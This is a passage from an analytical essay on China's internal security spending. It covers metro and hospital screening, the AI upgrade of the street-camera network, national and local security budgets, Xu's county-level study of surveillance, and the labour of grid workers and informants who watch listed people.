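Central review replaces the person who watches the screen, but other workers still direct passengers to the machine, pass a detector over them, open bags and deal with anyone who objects. When Guangzhou Metro began requiring every item to go through a scanner, its staff had to inspect passengers and bags by hand after each alarm, according to Newsgd's *Guangzhou Metro announces enhanced security checks, advises passengers to plan ahead*.

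These tasks also limit how much faster the queue can move. *Throughput Efficiency Analysis for Urban Rail Transit Security Screening Passenger*, which uses passing times from one station, finds that central review lets 3.3 per cent more passengers with bags through in the morning peak and 10.1 per cent more in the evening peak.

A rule change can quickly outweigh such gains. On 19 July 2026 Shenzhen Metro ordered that all bags go through X-ray machines and that staff check every passenger with a handheld detector. The next day people queued for 20 to 30 minutes, in lines that ran out of the stations. The metro company responded to criticism by speeding up the installation of smart metal-detector gates and sending more staff, according to The Standard's *Shenzhen Metro introduces three improvements after strict security checks cause chaos*. The improvements it announced did not include dropping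 the rule. By Tuesday evening the wait at one busy station was down to about a minute.

However, checks do not always increase. In March 2025 Shenzhen planned passages from its North Railway Station to the metro for passengers who had already been checked before boarding their train. Wang Zhan (2025) reports that these passengers had until then needed a second check, in *‘No security check’ channels to link Shenzhen North Railway Station*.

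### Why spending can rise anyway

Sinopsis argues that the screening industry has reasons to grow that are largely unrelated to the cost of checking one bag. One is that nobody sees the total cost, which is spread across many budgets. Shanghai's metro company pays for its own screening, while in Shenzhen the police pay. Beijing divides the cost among several companies and a command office, and cities such as Hefei and Qingdao pay from the local budget. Shenzhen first disclosed its metro screening subsidy in 2024, and Sinopsis puts it at 1.2 to 2.5 billion yuan a year. Hospitals and courts list the cost of their gates under other budget headings.

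Sinopsis calls this dispersal of spending a deliberate political choice, but offers no direct evidence of intent. Different bodies run metros, hospitals and courts, so the spending would be dispersed even without such a choice. The dispersal does affect who wants to automate, because a metro company gains much more from needing fewer reviewers if it pays them itself than if the police bureau does.

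Each new generation of screening equipment also brings another round of purchases. Suppliers offer CT scanners, body scanners, AI review and now large AI models for screening. Safety campaigns speed up the buying. In 2024, the aviation authority issued six new screening standards and new railway screening rules took effect. That July, after an attacker killed a doctor in a Wenzhou hospital, hospitals across the country hurried to install scanners.

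Local governments gain from the purchases too. A city's "Safe Hospital" project may combine scanners, cameras, riot gear and a police post, and cost from a few million to tens of millions of yuan. Local dealers and security firms get the business, while health officials and the police get credit for preventing incidents.

Screening also provides jobs. At the end of 2023 China had 6.76 million registered private security workers, up from 5.22 million in 2020. Sinopsis estimates that 400,000 to 500,000 of the new jobs involved screening. Even the lower figure is more than 170 times the cut in Guangzhou.

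### How suppliers sell to the police

*The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 said their products would reduce the need for manpower at a time when forces were short of frontline officers. One of them, Tiandy, showed a camera that it says can measure the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of six people at once, in about ten seconds and with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Four such cameras would cover two dozen people waiting for interrogation.

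Measuring detainees' blood pressure from a distance may give police a new task, with equipment to buy and alarms to answer, rather than replace an officer. Tiandy also said its technology could flag officers who leave a detainee alone or question a suspect without a colleague present. That would address the agent problem if someone outside the police station saw the alerts.

Other sales pitches targeted unrest more directly. At an industry conference in Beijing in 2025, a researcher from the Ministry of Public Security said robots could take over some street patrols and learn to spot protest banners. Companies there also offered to help police track migrant workers and people who complain to the government. Vivian Wang (2025), in *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, found it hard to tell which products worked and which were hype to win contracts.

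Some of these products do sell. Wang reports that SDIC Intelligence, a state-owned exhibitor, had won a 2 million dollar contract to analyse people's movements for a county in the south-west. In *How to catch a baddie*, Tay (2026) reports from a fair in Lianyungang in September 2026 that Nexwise has sold its robot dog, which can fire a net at an attacker, to 30 cities in nine provinces. Tay also cites China Daily figures showing that police spending on information technology rose from 10.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 25.5 billion in 2025, or about 9 per cent a year.

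Sales alone cannot show that the products save labour. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that surveillance can deter people even if it isn't very accurate, as long as they believe someone is watching. If she is right, a police chief may be satisfied with a system that performs badly, and a supplier has less reason to improve it.

### A techno-security complex or an ordinary market

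The idea of a techno-security complex implies that suppliers and their partners in government generate the spending, rather than merely serve a demand that exists without them. The industry's ownership supports this view. According to Sinopsis, state capital or local governments in practice control most of its firms. The leading scanner maker, Nuctech, grew out of Tsinghua University, and the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation holds 21 per cent of it. State bodies are therefore often involved in a sale as both buyer and seller.

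Foreign sales make suppliers somewhat less dependent on Chinese police budgets, but the state supports these sales too. Between 2000 and 2022, Chinese state-linked bodies used grants and loans to provide scanners to 65 low- and middle-income countries. Once a country has the machines, it depends on the supplier for maintenance, parts and software for 8 to 15 years.

But the timing of orders fits an ordinary market better than an industry that creates its own demand. Hospitals bought scanners after a killing, and airports and railways bought equipment to meet new rules. Sinopsis describes the industry as self-reproducing, yet it also expects the equipment market to shrink to between 10 and 13 billion yuan a year after about 2027, when the current round of replacements ends. An industry that could create its own demand should be able to prevent a fall of a third or more.

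Part of the demand for screening also comes from concern for ordinary safety. China's recorded rates of violent crime are low for a middle-income country, and Sinopsis accepts that screening may contribute, although nobody can separate its effect from that of other policing. Screening does not catch everything. In May 2026, after passengers on the Guangzhou Metro identified a pickpocket, the pickpocket attacked them with pepper spray that had got through the checks. Still, if a gate keeps a knife out of a hospital, it protects patients and staff, so it would be wrong to count its whole cost as spending on political control.

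On this evidence, suppliers profit from campaigns and encourage upgrades, but officials create most of the demand. This is a weaker claim than the techno-security complex thesis, but it still gives little reason to expect spending to fall. An official who relaxes a check risks being blamed for the next attack, while the cost of keeping it is spread across passengers and several budgets.

Automation could also create a problem for officials who use gate screening to provide jobs. Sinopsis warns that the low-paid jobs will disappear while the people who need them remain. It is doubtful that these jobs provide much stability, since some screeners at high-speed railway stations earn only 1,750 yuan a month, and some county-level workers pay agents 28,000 yuan to get a post. High turnover also lets employers cut staff by leaving vacancies unfilled, which avoids a mass dismissal that could provoke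 protests. The people who lose out are then mostly those who would have applied for the jobs.

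## The camera network and the local budgets that pay for it

A 97 per cent cut in Guangzhou's image reviewers makes almost no difference to a national security budget of about 1.5 trillion yuan. Most of that money goes to police, courts and paramilitary troops, so AI can lower the total only if it saves labour across whole police forces. Street cameras are a likely source of such savings, because China has the world's largest camera network and watching the footage takes people a great deal of time.

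### The network of the 2010s

In 2015 nine Party and government bodies jointly called for video surveillance across China to fight crime and protect social stability. Local governments made most of the purchases, according to ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance*, an analysis of about 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020. The central government contributed little. ChinaFile cites 3.1 billion yuan in central money for Sharp Eyes, a programme that extended the camera network into the countryside. Analysts think Chinese authorities spent about 300 billion yuan buying and installing the first generation of equipment, according to Olcott's *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Financial Times, 2026).

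The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* explains that the network could recognise faces and number plates, but ran on hardware that is now outdated and sent its footage to central data centres. Police could search the footage automatically only if they already had a picture of what they were looking for. Otherwise someone had to watch it. Minxin Pei, a specialist on Chinese governance at Claremont McKenna College, told Olcott that the old system was reactive and poor at detecting the intentions of people the police were not already watching.

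A series of violent attacks in public places exposed this weakness. In 2024 the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, told police forces to upgrade their equipment and use AI to predict trouble.

### What the upgrade saves and what it adds

Olcott examined 12 tenders and spoke to people in the industry. The upgrade consists of three changes, and each removes some costs and adds others.

| Change | Costs it removes | Costs it adds |
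|---|---|---|
| Cameras with built-in vision and language models | Some live watching, and some processing in data centres | Cameras at up to three times the old price, and staff to answer alerts |
| Text search of footage | Hours of manual review | Software and its updates |
| Local "AI PCs" | Part of the cloud computing bill, and the immediate replacement of old cameras | New servers to buy, maintain and eventually replace |

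The savings and the camera price come from Olcott. The entries for staff, updates and maintenance are inferences from how such systems run.

With text search, an officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching clips. The AI PCs replace the servers that collect video from a group of cameras and pass it to a data centre. They analyse the video on the spot, so a city can keep its old cameras and still get some of the new functions. Some local governments have chosen this cheaper option.

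Budgets in the tenders ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. The budget for Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, was 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras and software that detects abnormal behaviour, or about 5,100 yuan per camera. If each of China's roughly 3,000 counties and urban districts signed one contract for 10 million yuan, the total would be 30 billion, a tenth of what the first generation cost. The final sum could be much higher, because the first contracts mainly cover dense city areas and the surroundings of government and military buildings. A person familiar with Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, expects spending to rise quickly.

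Software saves some manual review, but less than the volume of footage suggests. Yaodu's 175 cameras record 4,200 hours of video a day, and watching all of it at normal speed would take 525 people working eight-hour shifts. No town employs that many people to watch screens, so most footage used to go unwatched. Analysing that footage with software adds coverage but saves no wages.

The new system lets police search recordings faster after a crime. An industry executive told Olcott that it "saves a lot of time" in Hangzhou, Hikvision's home city. But it saves money only if the force then employs fewer people or pays less overtime. Officers may instead spend the time responding to the new cameras' alerts about crowds, erratic driving or a person lingering by a bridge. Checking on the person by the bridge may save a life, but it is an additional service that also costs money.

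### The security budget since 2010

By 2025, total security spending in yuan was nearly three times the 2010 figure that had alarmed the Tsinghua sociologists, but its share of all government spending had barely changed since 2012.

| Year | Public security (billion yuan) | Average yearly growth since previous row | Share of all spending | Local share of public security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 552 | – | – | – |
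| 2012 | 711 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 83% |
| 2017 (budget) | 1,240 | 11.8% | – | – |
| 2022 | 1,440 | 3.0% | 5.5% | 86% |
| 2025 (budget) | 1,545 | 2.4% | 5.2% | 84% |

The growth rates are nominal, so they include inflation. The 2025 total comes from a chart by Zhu (2025) in the state newspaper China Youth Daily, and the other rows come from official statistics. Governments spent 28.7 trillion yuan in 2025, less than the 29.7 trillion they had planned. If the security agencies spent their full budget, their share was 5.4 per cent of actual spending, rather than the 5.2 per cent planned.

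There is no comparable national total for 2026 because China's annual budget reports break spending down only at the central level, according to the Washington think tank CSIS. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) lists central public security spending of 243.848 billion yuan for 2025 and a budget of 258.269 billion for 2026, a rise of 5.9 per cent. Pei estimates that local governments pay about 85 per cent of the national bill, which agrees with the official shares in the table.

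Central public security spending is also a poor guide to spending on cameras, because much of it goes to the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force for internal security. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* puts the force's funding from the central budget at 154.6 billion yuan in 2024. That equals nearly two-thirds of central public security spending in 2025.

Growth in security spending slowed sharply after 2017, when the camera network was in place and AI was improving. Part of the slowdown came from a reorganisation in 2018, when the government moved firefighters and some other units into a new Ministry of Emergency Management, whose budget falls outside the security category. Adding back that ministry's 68.5 billion yuan for 2022 raises average growth since 2017 from 3 to 4 per cent a year, still far below the earlier rate. Growth in total government spending has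 slowed too, to only 1 per cent in 2025, so a general shortage of money explains the slowdown at least as well as savings from AI do.

### What the category leaves out

Public security spending covers the police, prosecutors, courts, the justice ministry and the Armed Police. In 2022 the police received 833 billion yuan, or 58 per cent of the total. The category excludes the Ministry of State Security, which handles espionage and political threats, and the Party's political-legal commissions, which direct the system. It also excludes security measures that other bodies pay for, such as the gates in metros and hospitals.

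Some of the cameras probably fall outside it as well. According to China Daily figures that Tay cites, police spent 10.8 billion yuan on information technology in 2015. Several years of spending at that rate would fall far short of the 300 billion yuan that the first camera network is thought to have cost. Unless that estimate is far too high, most of the money must have come from other budget lines or other agencies, such as transport departments and "smart city" offices.

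The total should not include the special bonds that the Ministry of Finance issues for "major national strategies and security capacity-building in key areas". The ministry raised 800 billion yuan through these bonds in 2025 and plans to raise the same amount in 2026, but most of the programme's earlier money seems to have gone into railways, highways, airports and other infrastructure.

### Why these totals cannot show a cheaper search

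If AI now does video work that would otherwise cost 15 billion yuan a year in police wages, the saving would be large for the people who run the cameras but only 1 per cent of the 2025 security budget. That budget grew by about 35 billion yuan a year between 2022 and 2025, so the saving would offset about five months of growth. Police IT spending was 25.5 billion yuan in 2025, less than 2 per cent of the total, so the cost of one search could fall by nine-tenths without visibly changing the national figures.

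Total spending can rise more slowly even if surveillance has not become cheaper. A city spends less in a year when it leaves its camera supplier unpaid or freezes police pay. Total spending can also rise while the cost per person watched falls, if the police watch more people. Separating these possibilities requires knowing how many searches and checks the police carry out and what they would have spent without the technology. National budgets contain neither number, but comparing places that got the technology early with places that got it late can help estimate the second.

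### What surveillance did to county budgets

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) makes such a comparison using the Golden Shield, a police surveillance project that the Ministry of Public Security began in 1998. The first phase, completed in 2005, built population databases and internet monitoring tools, and put identity card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. The second phase added street cameras.

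Xu starts from the premise that authoritarian rulers do not know who their determined opponents are, because people hide their views when they fear punishment. A government that cannot identify these opponents can spend on welfare and public services to win general goodwill. This spending won't win over the determined opponents, but it keeps people with more moderate views from joining them. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, detaining or harassing them costs less than keeping everyone content. Xu therefore expected surveillance to increase targeted repression and reduce spending that benefits the general population.

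Counties suit this test because they pay for both policing and welfare and got the systems at different times. Like Beraja and colleagues, Xu used a difference-in-differences design, but with data by county and year instead of prefecture and quarter. The coefficient β measures how much more the outcome changed in counties with a completed system than in those without.

For the first phase, Xu used county budgets from 1994 to 2007. In 2006 the ministry gave awards to about 40 prefectures for completing their systems. Xu treated these as early adopters and compared them with the other 280 or so. After 2005, counties in the early prefectures spent 11.6 per cent more on public security than they otherwise would have (β = 0.116, standard error 0.029).

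Counties that expected trouble might have built their systems first and would have spent more on security even without them. Xu therefore ran a second model that controls for the previous year's security spending, which gave an increase of only 3.6 per cent. A third method, which weights the comparison counties so that their earlier trends match those of the early adopters, gave 6.9 per cent. Xu treats the results of the first two methods as the upper and lower bounds.

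These budgets exclude the cost of the Golden Shield, most of which the central government paid. The increase was in the ordinary spending of police, prosecutors and courts, and total spending, including equipment, rose by more.

### More arrests and fewer public goods

For the second phase, Xu studied about 660 counties and districts that piloted the street cameras in three waves, completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. The outcome was the number of political prisoners from each county between 2006 and 2017, based on 4,531 usable cases in a database kept by a US congressional commission.

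Pilot counties each detained an average of 0.095 more political prisoners a year (standard error 0.028), or about one more every ten years. The increase is small, but large relative to the average of 0.13 a year. The result holds without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where detentions are most common. By 2017, the pilot counties no longer differed from the rest. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people may have learned to avoid surveillance, but the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

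In the first phase, counties with completed systems spent about 29 million yuan more on security than they otherwise would have, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Education spending showed no clear change. After the camera pilots, counties had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds and produced 4.7 per cent less grain than expected, while the numbers of school pupils and places in welfare homes did not clearly change. All these declines are relative, meaning that welfare and public goods still grew in the counties with surveillance, but by less than elsewhere.

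The evidence on security spending is stronger than the evidence on public goods. The budget data include only two years after the first phase, but three methods give the same direction of change. Grain output is an imperfect measure of public goods because it also falls when a growing city builds over farmland. Xu controls for population, land area and the size of local industry, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Security spending also includes ordinary policing and the courts, so it is an imperfect measure of repression.

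The technology Xu studied is also old. Databases from 2005 and street cameras from around 2010 are much less capable than the systems in Olcott's tenders, and they needed more people to run them. Xu's results therefore don't measure how many officers today's software replaces, but they show that an earlier fall in the cost of finding people led to more spending on police.

### How surveillance could feed the trap

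Security spending may have risen partly because finding people creates work for the police. Xu writes that when a petitioner on a police list books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. A county that once missed most of these journeys now has to respond to many more of them.

The decline in public goods could add to the grievances behind such journeys. Xu's theory assumes that protests need determined opponents to organise them, so a government that removes these people can safely provide fewer public goods to everyone else. This assumption fits political dissidents reasonably well, but it fits unpaid builders or homeowners in a dispute over fees much less well, because they have their own reasons to gather.

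Spending on welfare, agriculture and education together fell by about 16 million yuan more than security spending rose. Xu's comparison holds total county spending constant, so the counties must have spent the difference on something else. Xu notes that county leaders who save on redistribution can spend more on large development projects that help their careers. Whether they did so here is uncertain, but if they did, surveillance helped to pay for the kind of project that starts many land disputes.

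The result can still look like a saving to the rulers. If welfare counts as part of the cost of keeping people quiet, surveillance lowered that cost even though security spending rose. A government could continue this way for a long time if people who lose services never act together. But it would be cutting the spending that kept moderate citizens from joining protests, and would depend more on the police to detect and stop every attempt to organise.

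Xu's findings give little support to the hope that better information would lead the authorities to deal with grievances early. If surveillance had mainly served that purpose, welfare spending should have risen where the system detected discontent, but it fell behind. Xu cannot rule out that some counties directed benefits more precisely to particular people, but the rise in arrests suggests that this was not the main use of the information.

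### Can local governments keep paying?

Local governments pay most of the security bill, so a shortage of local money could cause the camera network to deteriorate regardless of what AI can do. Their own revenue rose by 2.4 per cent in 2025, but revenue in separate local funds, which depend heavily on land sales, fell by 8.2 per cent, according to the Ministry of Finance. Local spending from the main budget rose by just 0.2 per cent. Yicai Global's *China Redirects Fiscal Spending Toward Livelihood Programs as Infrastructure Outlays Fall* reports that local governments also held back on investment to reduce their debt risks, which contributed to the first nationwide fall in infrastructure investment since detailed records began in 2004.

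Some local governments have paid camera suppliers late or not at all, Olcott reports, and others hesitate to replace cameras because the new models cost so much more. Hikvision withdrew from five contracts in Xinjiang in 2024, and a person with direct knowledge told Olcott that payment problems were the cause.

Delay matters because outdoor cameras wear out. Most current cameras date from the mid-2010s, and years of heat and humidity have damaged them. If a network that cost 300 billion yuan lasts about ten years, replacing it costs roughly 30 billion yuan a year at the old prices. A 10 million yuan contract in every county and district would cover only one year of that cost. Unless cities also replace cameras through their ordinary budgets, the network could become smarter in some places while it decays in others.

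Beijing could easily fill a gap of 30 billion yuan, which is 0.3 per cent of the 10.4 trillion it plans to transfer to local governments in 2026. But the central government's own finances are strained. The planned national deficit for 2026 is a record 5.89 trillion yuan, and interest makes up almost a fifth of the central government's own spending, according to MERICS (2026), a German research institute on China. Interest spending across all levels of government was 22 per cent higher in the first two months of 2026 than a year earlier.

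Beijing appears to be protecting the security budget from cuts without favouring it over other spending. The finance ministry promises to guarantee funding for law enforcement, but its listed priorities for central spending in 2026 are diplomacy, defence, science, education, national reserves and debt interest, with no mention of public security. The planned increase for security is 5.9 per cent, close to the 5.5 per cent for central government spending as a whole and below the 7 per cent for defence and 10 per cent for science.

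Falling AI prices could help cities more than a transfer from Beijing, but the evidence so far is mixed. Hikvision (2026) advertises its latest AI models as a way to run sites with less money and manual work, though this is a supplier's claim about its own product. The new cameras cost up to three times as much as older ones but do more, so analysing an hour of video may now cost less. AI PCs offer the clearest saving because one PC can serve many existing cameras and reduce the cloud bill, but cities must still pay to replace cameras ruined by the weather.

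A shortage of money is therefore more likely to make the network uneven than to make it fail. Rich cities such as Hangzhou already have the new systems, and Beijing can pay for them in places it considers sensitive. Poorer counties will probably keep old cameras for longer and buy AI PCs where they can afford them. This would repeat the mismatch between threats and budgets that Greitens found for earlier years.

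Police forces that run short of money can also turn to other sources, as those in Qinghai and Ningxia did in the 1990s. In spring 2025 China's top prosecutors began a campaign against police who travel outside their own jurisdictions to fine companies or seize their property for profit, a practice known as "deep-sea fishing". A local force that pays for its cameras this way creates new grievances, and any protests over them may take place in another province, where it has no cameras.

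## Grid workers, informants and the watch on listed people

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends more on people and organisation than on cameras or software. Officials and informants visit homes, check where petitioners are and stop them from travelling, and Pei thinks most of this work still needs a person. If he is right, better cameras will do little to ease the manpower limit.

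Pei calls the system's purpose preventive repression, which means finding and deterring likely opponents before they act. He told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, that the Party learned to value this after 1989, when a massacre ended the protests but badly damaged its credibility.

### Pei's estimates

Most of China's nearly 3,000 counties and urban districts publish yearbooks in which local offices list their achievements. Some inadvertently reveal details about informants and watch lists, which Pei used to make national estimates, as he describes in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024). He estimates that *xinxiyuan*, the most common type of informant, make up 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. This excludes the specialised informants whom the police recruit. By comparison, China has about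 2 million uniformed police.

Pei estimates that 7.3 to 12.7 million people are on two watch lists. The police run the list of "key populations". Local political-legal committees probably run the list of "key individuals", who include repeat petitioners, followers of banned religious groups, former soldiers and members of ethnic minorities. Cheung gives Pei's estimate as 0.76 to 0.91 per cent of the population, or 10.6 to 12.7 million, so the lower figure is uncertain.

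These totals are reliable only if the counties that published these details are typical. The method also favours Pei's conclusion, because a yearbook may mention that a county recruited informants but is unlikely to explain how its tracking software works. Pei says outsiders know little about the high-tech side because the details are secret. His figures are good evidence that the human network is huge, but weaker evidence that it matters more than the technology.

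Most informants keep a general watch rather than spy on particular targets. Pei told Cheung that only about 3 per cent of the information from *xinxiyuan* concerns dissidents, banned groups and similar targets, and that the rest describes what is going on in society. He found a breakdown of the informants whom the police recruit in a police gazetteer from Shaanxi province. About 10 per cent infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40 per cent watch places such as stations and shopping malls, and the other half pass on whatever they hear.

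The *xinxiyuan* are hard to replace partly because most of them work without pay, so software would save no wages. They are also harder to evade than cameras, because nobody knows which colleague is informing. In *The Sentinel State*, an interview about the book, Pei told Kuo that companies and universities also cover part of the cost of surveillance by paying their own security staff. All this lets the political police stay small, at perhaps 100,000 officers. If China had as many secret police per head as East Germany did, it would have 8.4 million.

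### Growing duties, uncertain headcount

Grid workers are the people in this network most likely to be paid. A typical grid has about 1,000 residents in 300 to 500 households. Beijing's Dongcheng district first tried the system in 2004. By 2020, Jiangsu reported 300,000 grid workers, Zhejiang 330,000 and Shandong 275,000. Pei warns in *Grid Management* that many of these workers are existing neighbourhood staff with a new title, because the central government ordered the system but sent no dedicated money. In Dazhou, Sichuan, only 3 per cent of grid workers were paid full-time staff.

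*Serving the People by Controlling Them* (Grünberg, Drinhausen and Davey, 2025) puts the latest national total at more than 4.5 million grid workers, a figure that dates from the Covid-19 pandemic. There has been no clear sign of a cut since then. The paper gives 5,000 registered grid workers for Beijing's Shunyi district in 2023 and about 4,500 for 2024, but these are round numbers, and no evidence links the difference to software.

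Official plans point towards a larger permanent staff. In April 2024 the Party and the government set a target of 18 community workers per 10,000 residents, according to South China Morning Post's *It helped China enforce zero-Covid*. That would be about 2.5 million people nationwide. Local governments can fill these posts with qualified grid workers, so the plan may move existing workers into better jobs without adding many people.

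The evidence that their duties are growing is stronger. After a series of violent attacks, including one in November 2024 in which a driver killed 35 people in Zhuhai, officials began looking for "five-loss individuals", people with life setbacks, failed investments, family disputes, mental disorders or "emotional imbalance". Wong (2025) reports in *China Ups Surveillance of Troubled People to Quell Rising Unrest* that some grid workers now have to track them. An order posted online by a user in Yunnan required community Party secretaries to check people's backgrounds and report on them twice a month.

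Local governments also look for cheaper helpers. An office in Liaoning encouraged delivery riders and other gig workers to become part-time grid workers and "mobile probes" in return for benefits such as rest stations. Radio Free Asia's *China ramps up surveillance of residents through video cameras* (2025) quotes a Chongqing official who praised the city's precise monitoring but said that "the key to governance lies in people". The official also described a network with more than 10,000 Party volunteers.

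Grid workers' wages could be a substantial expense. Pei calculated that one full-time worker per grid, at 3,000 yuan a month, would cost 50.4 billion yuan a year, or 3 per cent of the 2025 public security budget. Grünberg and colleagues scaled up Shunyi's costs to the whole country and got 186 billion, or 12 per cent. Most of the difference comes from staffing, because Shunyi has one grid worker for every 290 residents, compared with one for every 1,000 in Pei's estimate. The actual wage bill is unknown because so many grid workers are volunteers or already hold another public job.

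### What AI can take over

In 2019, Chonggang, a township in Ningxia, issued rules requiring each grid worker to visit at least ten households a week and report at least one incident. Grid workers had to visit high-priority people, such as drug users and petitioners, every week, and "key petitioners" every day. If poor work led to a group petition or protest, the grid worker faced a penalty.

AI can combine records, video and social media posts into a file on each household, but someone has to collect much of the information first. In *Weaving the Net*, a grid data worker in Shenzhen describes going from building to building with a mobile device, knocking on doors and asking questions. AI can more easily relieve grid workers of other duties. In a district of Suqian, in Jiangsu, AI assistants answer residents' questions about schools and social security in grid chat groups, according to People's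 Daily's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026). The assistants also sort complaints and forward them to grid workers. Community staff told a legal newspaper in Zhejiang in May 2026 that they wanted more such tools so they could concentrate on their main work.

Phones already do much of the work of confirming where people are, though Pei counts this among the tasks that people must do. He told Cheung that when someone travels from Beijing to Shanghai, the Shanghai police know where they are as soon as they turn on their phone. The German broadcaster DW describes a test version of a remote tracking system for the police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. The test version contained real data and a watch list. On an ordinary day a phone's location is probably enough, but if people wrap their phones in foil, leave them at home or wear a mask, an officer or grid worker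 has to go and look.

On sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target. Software can alert the team when the target leaves home, but people still have to stop the target from travelling.

Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, describes the surveillance of the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu who are fighting the seizure of their land. The government receives their train bookings, messages and phone calls, and more than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried to go to Beijing 20 times in the past few years, and masked men have seized them, often before they could leave. They did reach the national petition office in February 2023, but police took them from their hotel two days later.

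According to the criminal charges against members of the family, police spent about $37,000 stopping the family's petitions. If all of that went on the 20 attempts, each cost about 13,000 yuan. In 2010, an official in Yun'an said one petition case in Beijing cost at least 20,000 yuan. The two figures may cover different expenses, but I see no sign in them that tracking has made interception cheap.

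**Mediation.** In Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou with many online retailers, an "AI mediator" phones people who have complained to the market regulator and asks for the details. The district received more than a million complaints and reports about online shopping in 2025, too many for its human mediators, according to 胡, 刘 and 方 (2026). Peking University and the political-legal committee of Cao County, in Shandong, have built a more ambitious system that finds the relevant laws and suggests how to resolve a dispute. Huanqiu's *北京大学城市治理研究院发布城市治理大模型UGGPT* (2026) reports that they tested it in the county, which has 1.7 million people.

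Such systems could shorten queues and leave mediators more time for difficult cases. They work best for disputes like refunds, where the sums are small and the rules clear. In a dispute over land or wages, the hard part is usually making the developer or employer pay, which takes an official or judge with the authority and will to do it.

Officials persuade people partly through what they can offer or take away. In 2024 a 68-year-old former prisoner in Zhejiang walked into a government office and threatened revenge on his neighbours. Wong reports that the local branch of the Central Society Work Department, a Party agency founded in 2023, arranged counselling for him and extra time to repay some debts. A chatbot could have listened to him and told him which benefits he qualified for, but an official still had to get him the extra time. Pei says the Party can also threaten people's jobs and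 prospects. Such a threat probably carries more weight from an official who can act on it.

### Half a million watchers

A rough calculation shows how much labour phone tracking might save. Suppose the lists contain 10 million people, and the authorities assign a team of five to watch each of one per cent of them round the clock on sensitive dates. That makes 100,000 targets and 500,000 watchers, equal in number to a quarter of the uniformed police. Each team could keep only one person on duty at a time, with each member working about 34 hours a week. Keeping five on duty at once, in three shifts, would take 1.5 million people.

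All the numbers in the table are based on two assumptions. The first is that phone alerts let one team cover ten targets, because it only has to go out when one of them moves. The second is that a fifth of the targets can't share a team, because they are too important or too good at evading tracking.

| Arrangement | Targets | Watchers |
|---|---|---|
| One team per target | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| One team per ten targets | 100,000 | 50,000 |
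| One team per ten targets, but a fifth keep their own team | 100,000 | 140,000 |
| The same mix, with all the original watchers | 357,000 | 500,000 |

The saving of 360,000 watchers in the third row depends on targets rarely moving at the same time. Petitioners often travel at the same time, because they want to be in Beijing when the legislature meets. The average county would have 33 targets, and its officials might have to stop several on the same morning. An official whose promotion depends on stopping every target would probably keep spare teams.

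Even the full saving would reduce the payroll only slightly. If there are 30 sensitive days a year, 360,000 watchers work about as many hours on those days as 25,000 people working 40 hours a week do in a year. Many of the watchers are officials, judges and volunteers who would return to their other duties, and the state would still pay the same salaries.

Ordinary monitoring of listed people takes less labor than it seems to. Visiting each of the 10 million listed people for half an hour every week would take as much work as 125,000 full-time jobs. Split among 4.5 million grid workers, that would be about two visits a week each.

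AI could matter more if the lists grow. Pei warns that the system works well only while about one per cent of the population is listed, and that adding another one per cent could overwhelm it. In the last row of the table, tracking lets the same number of watchers cover more than three times as many targets. This could keep the system from being overwhelmed in a long recession, but its cost would not fall, and it would still watch only people officials had already listed.

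### Fengqiao and the reports from the grids

The Party calls its model for resolving disputes locally the "Fengqiao experience". In 1963 Mao Zedong praised Fengqiao, a district in Zhejiang where officials had mobilised residents to identify and round up "reactionary elements". Xi Jinping has revived the name, which now covers a mix of mediation, political education and neighbourhood monitoring. Since 2019 the Ministry of Public Security has upgraded more than 1,300 police stations to follow the model, according to Grünberg and colleagues. Court officials also travel around counties to mediate disputes over land, licences and contracts.

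This could weaken the stability maintenance trap, since a villager who gets a fair settlement at home has no reason to petition. But under the model's slogans, disputes must stay in the village or town. Like the one-vote veto, that gives local officials an incentive to prevent petitions whether or not they settle the dispute.

Companies, universities and government researchers are trying to use AI to make more use of what grid workers report. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, has collected patents and plans for such systems. Huawei has filed a patent for software that pinpoints where grid workers took their photographs. A research unit under the Jiangxi government wants to predict incidents from data that grid workers upload, and a Sichuan University design would send grid workers real-time warnings based on video, social media and sensors. Other patents describe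 systems that score people by risk. In August 2025 China's cabinet called for a security system in which AI and people work together, but most of these designs may never go into use.

Systems already in use often create tasks for people. In Fuyang, Anhui, street cameras detect unlicensed vendors and warn them through a loudspeaker. If the vendors stay, the system sends the case to nearby officers. The warnings may save officers some trips, but officers may also have to handle vendors whom nobody would have noticed before.

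Poor reports could limit what AI learns from the grids. Grid workers sometimes invent incidents to meet their reporting targets, and Pei finds that 90 per cent of rural reports are trivial or useless. Software could filter out many of these, but it cannot recover a dispute that a grid worker chose not to mention. Technology can also check whether grid workers do their rounds. In Shanghai's Jing'an district, they wear wristbands that connect to sensors along their patrol routes. The wristbands deal with only a small part of the agent problem, because they can show that a worker reached a building but not what the residents said.

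### Weber's reply

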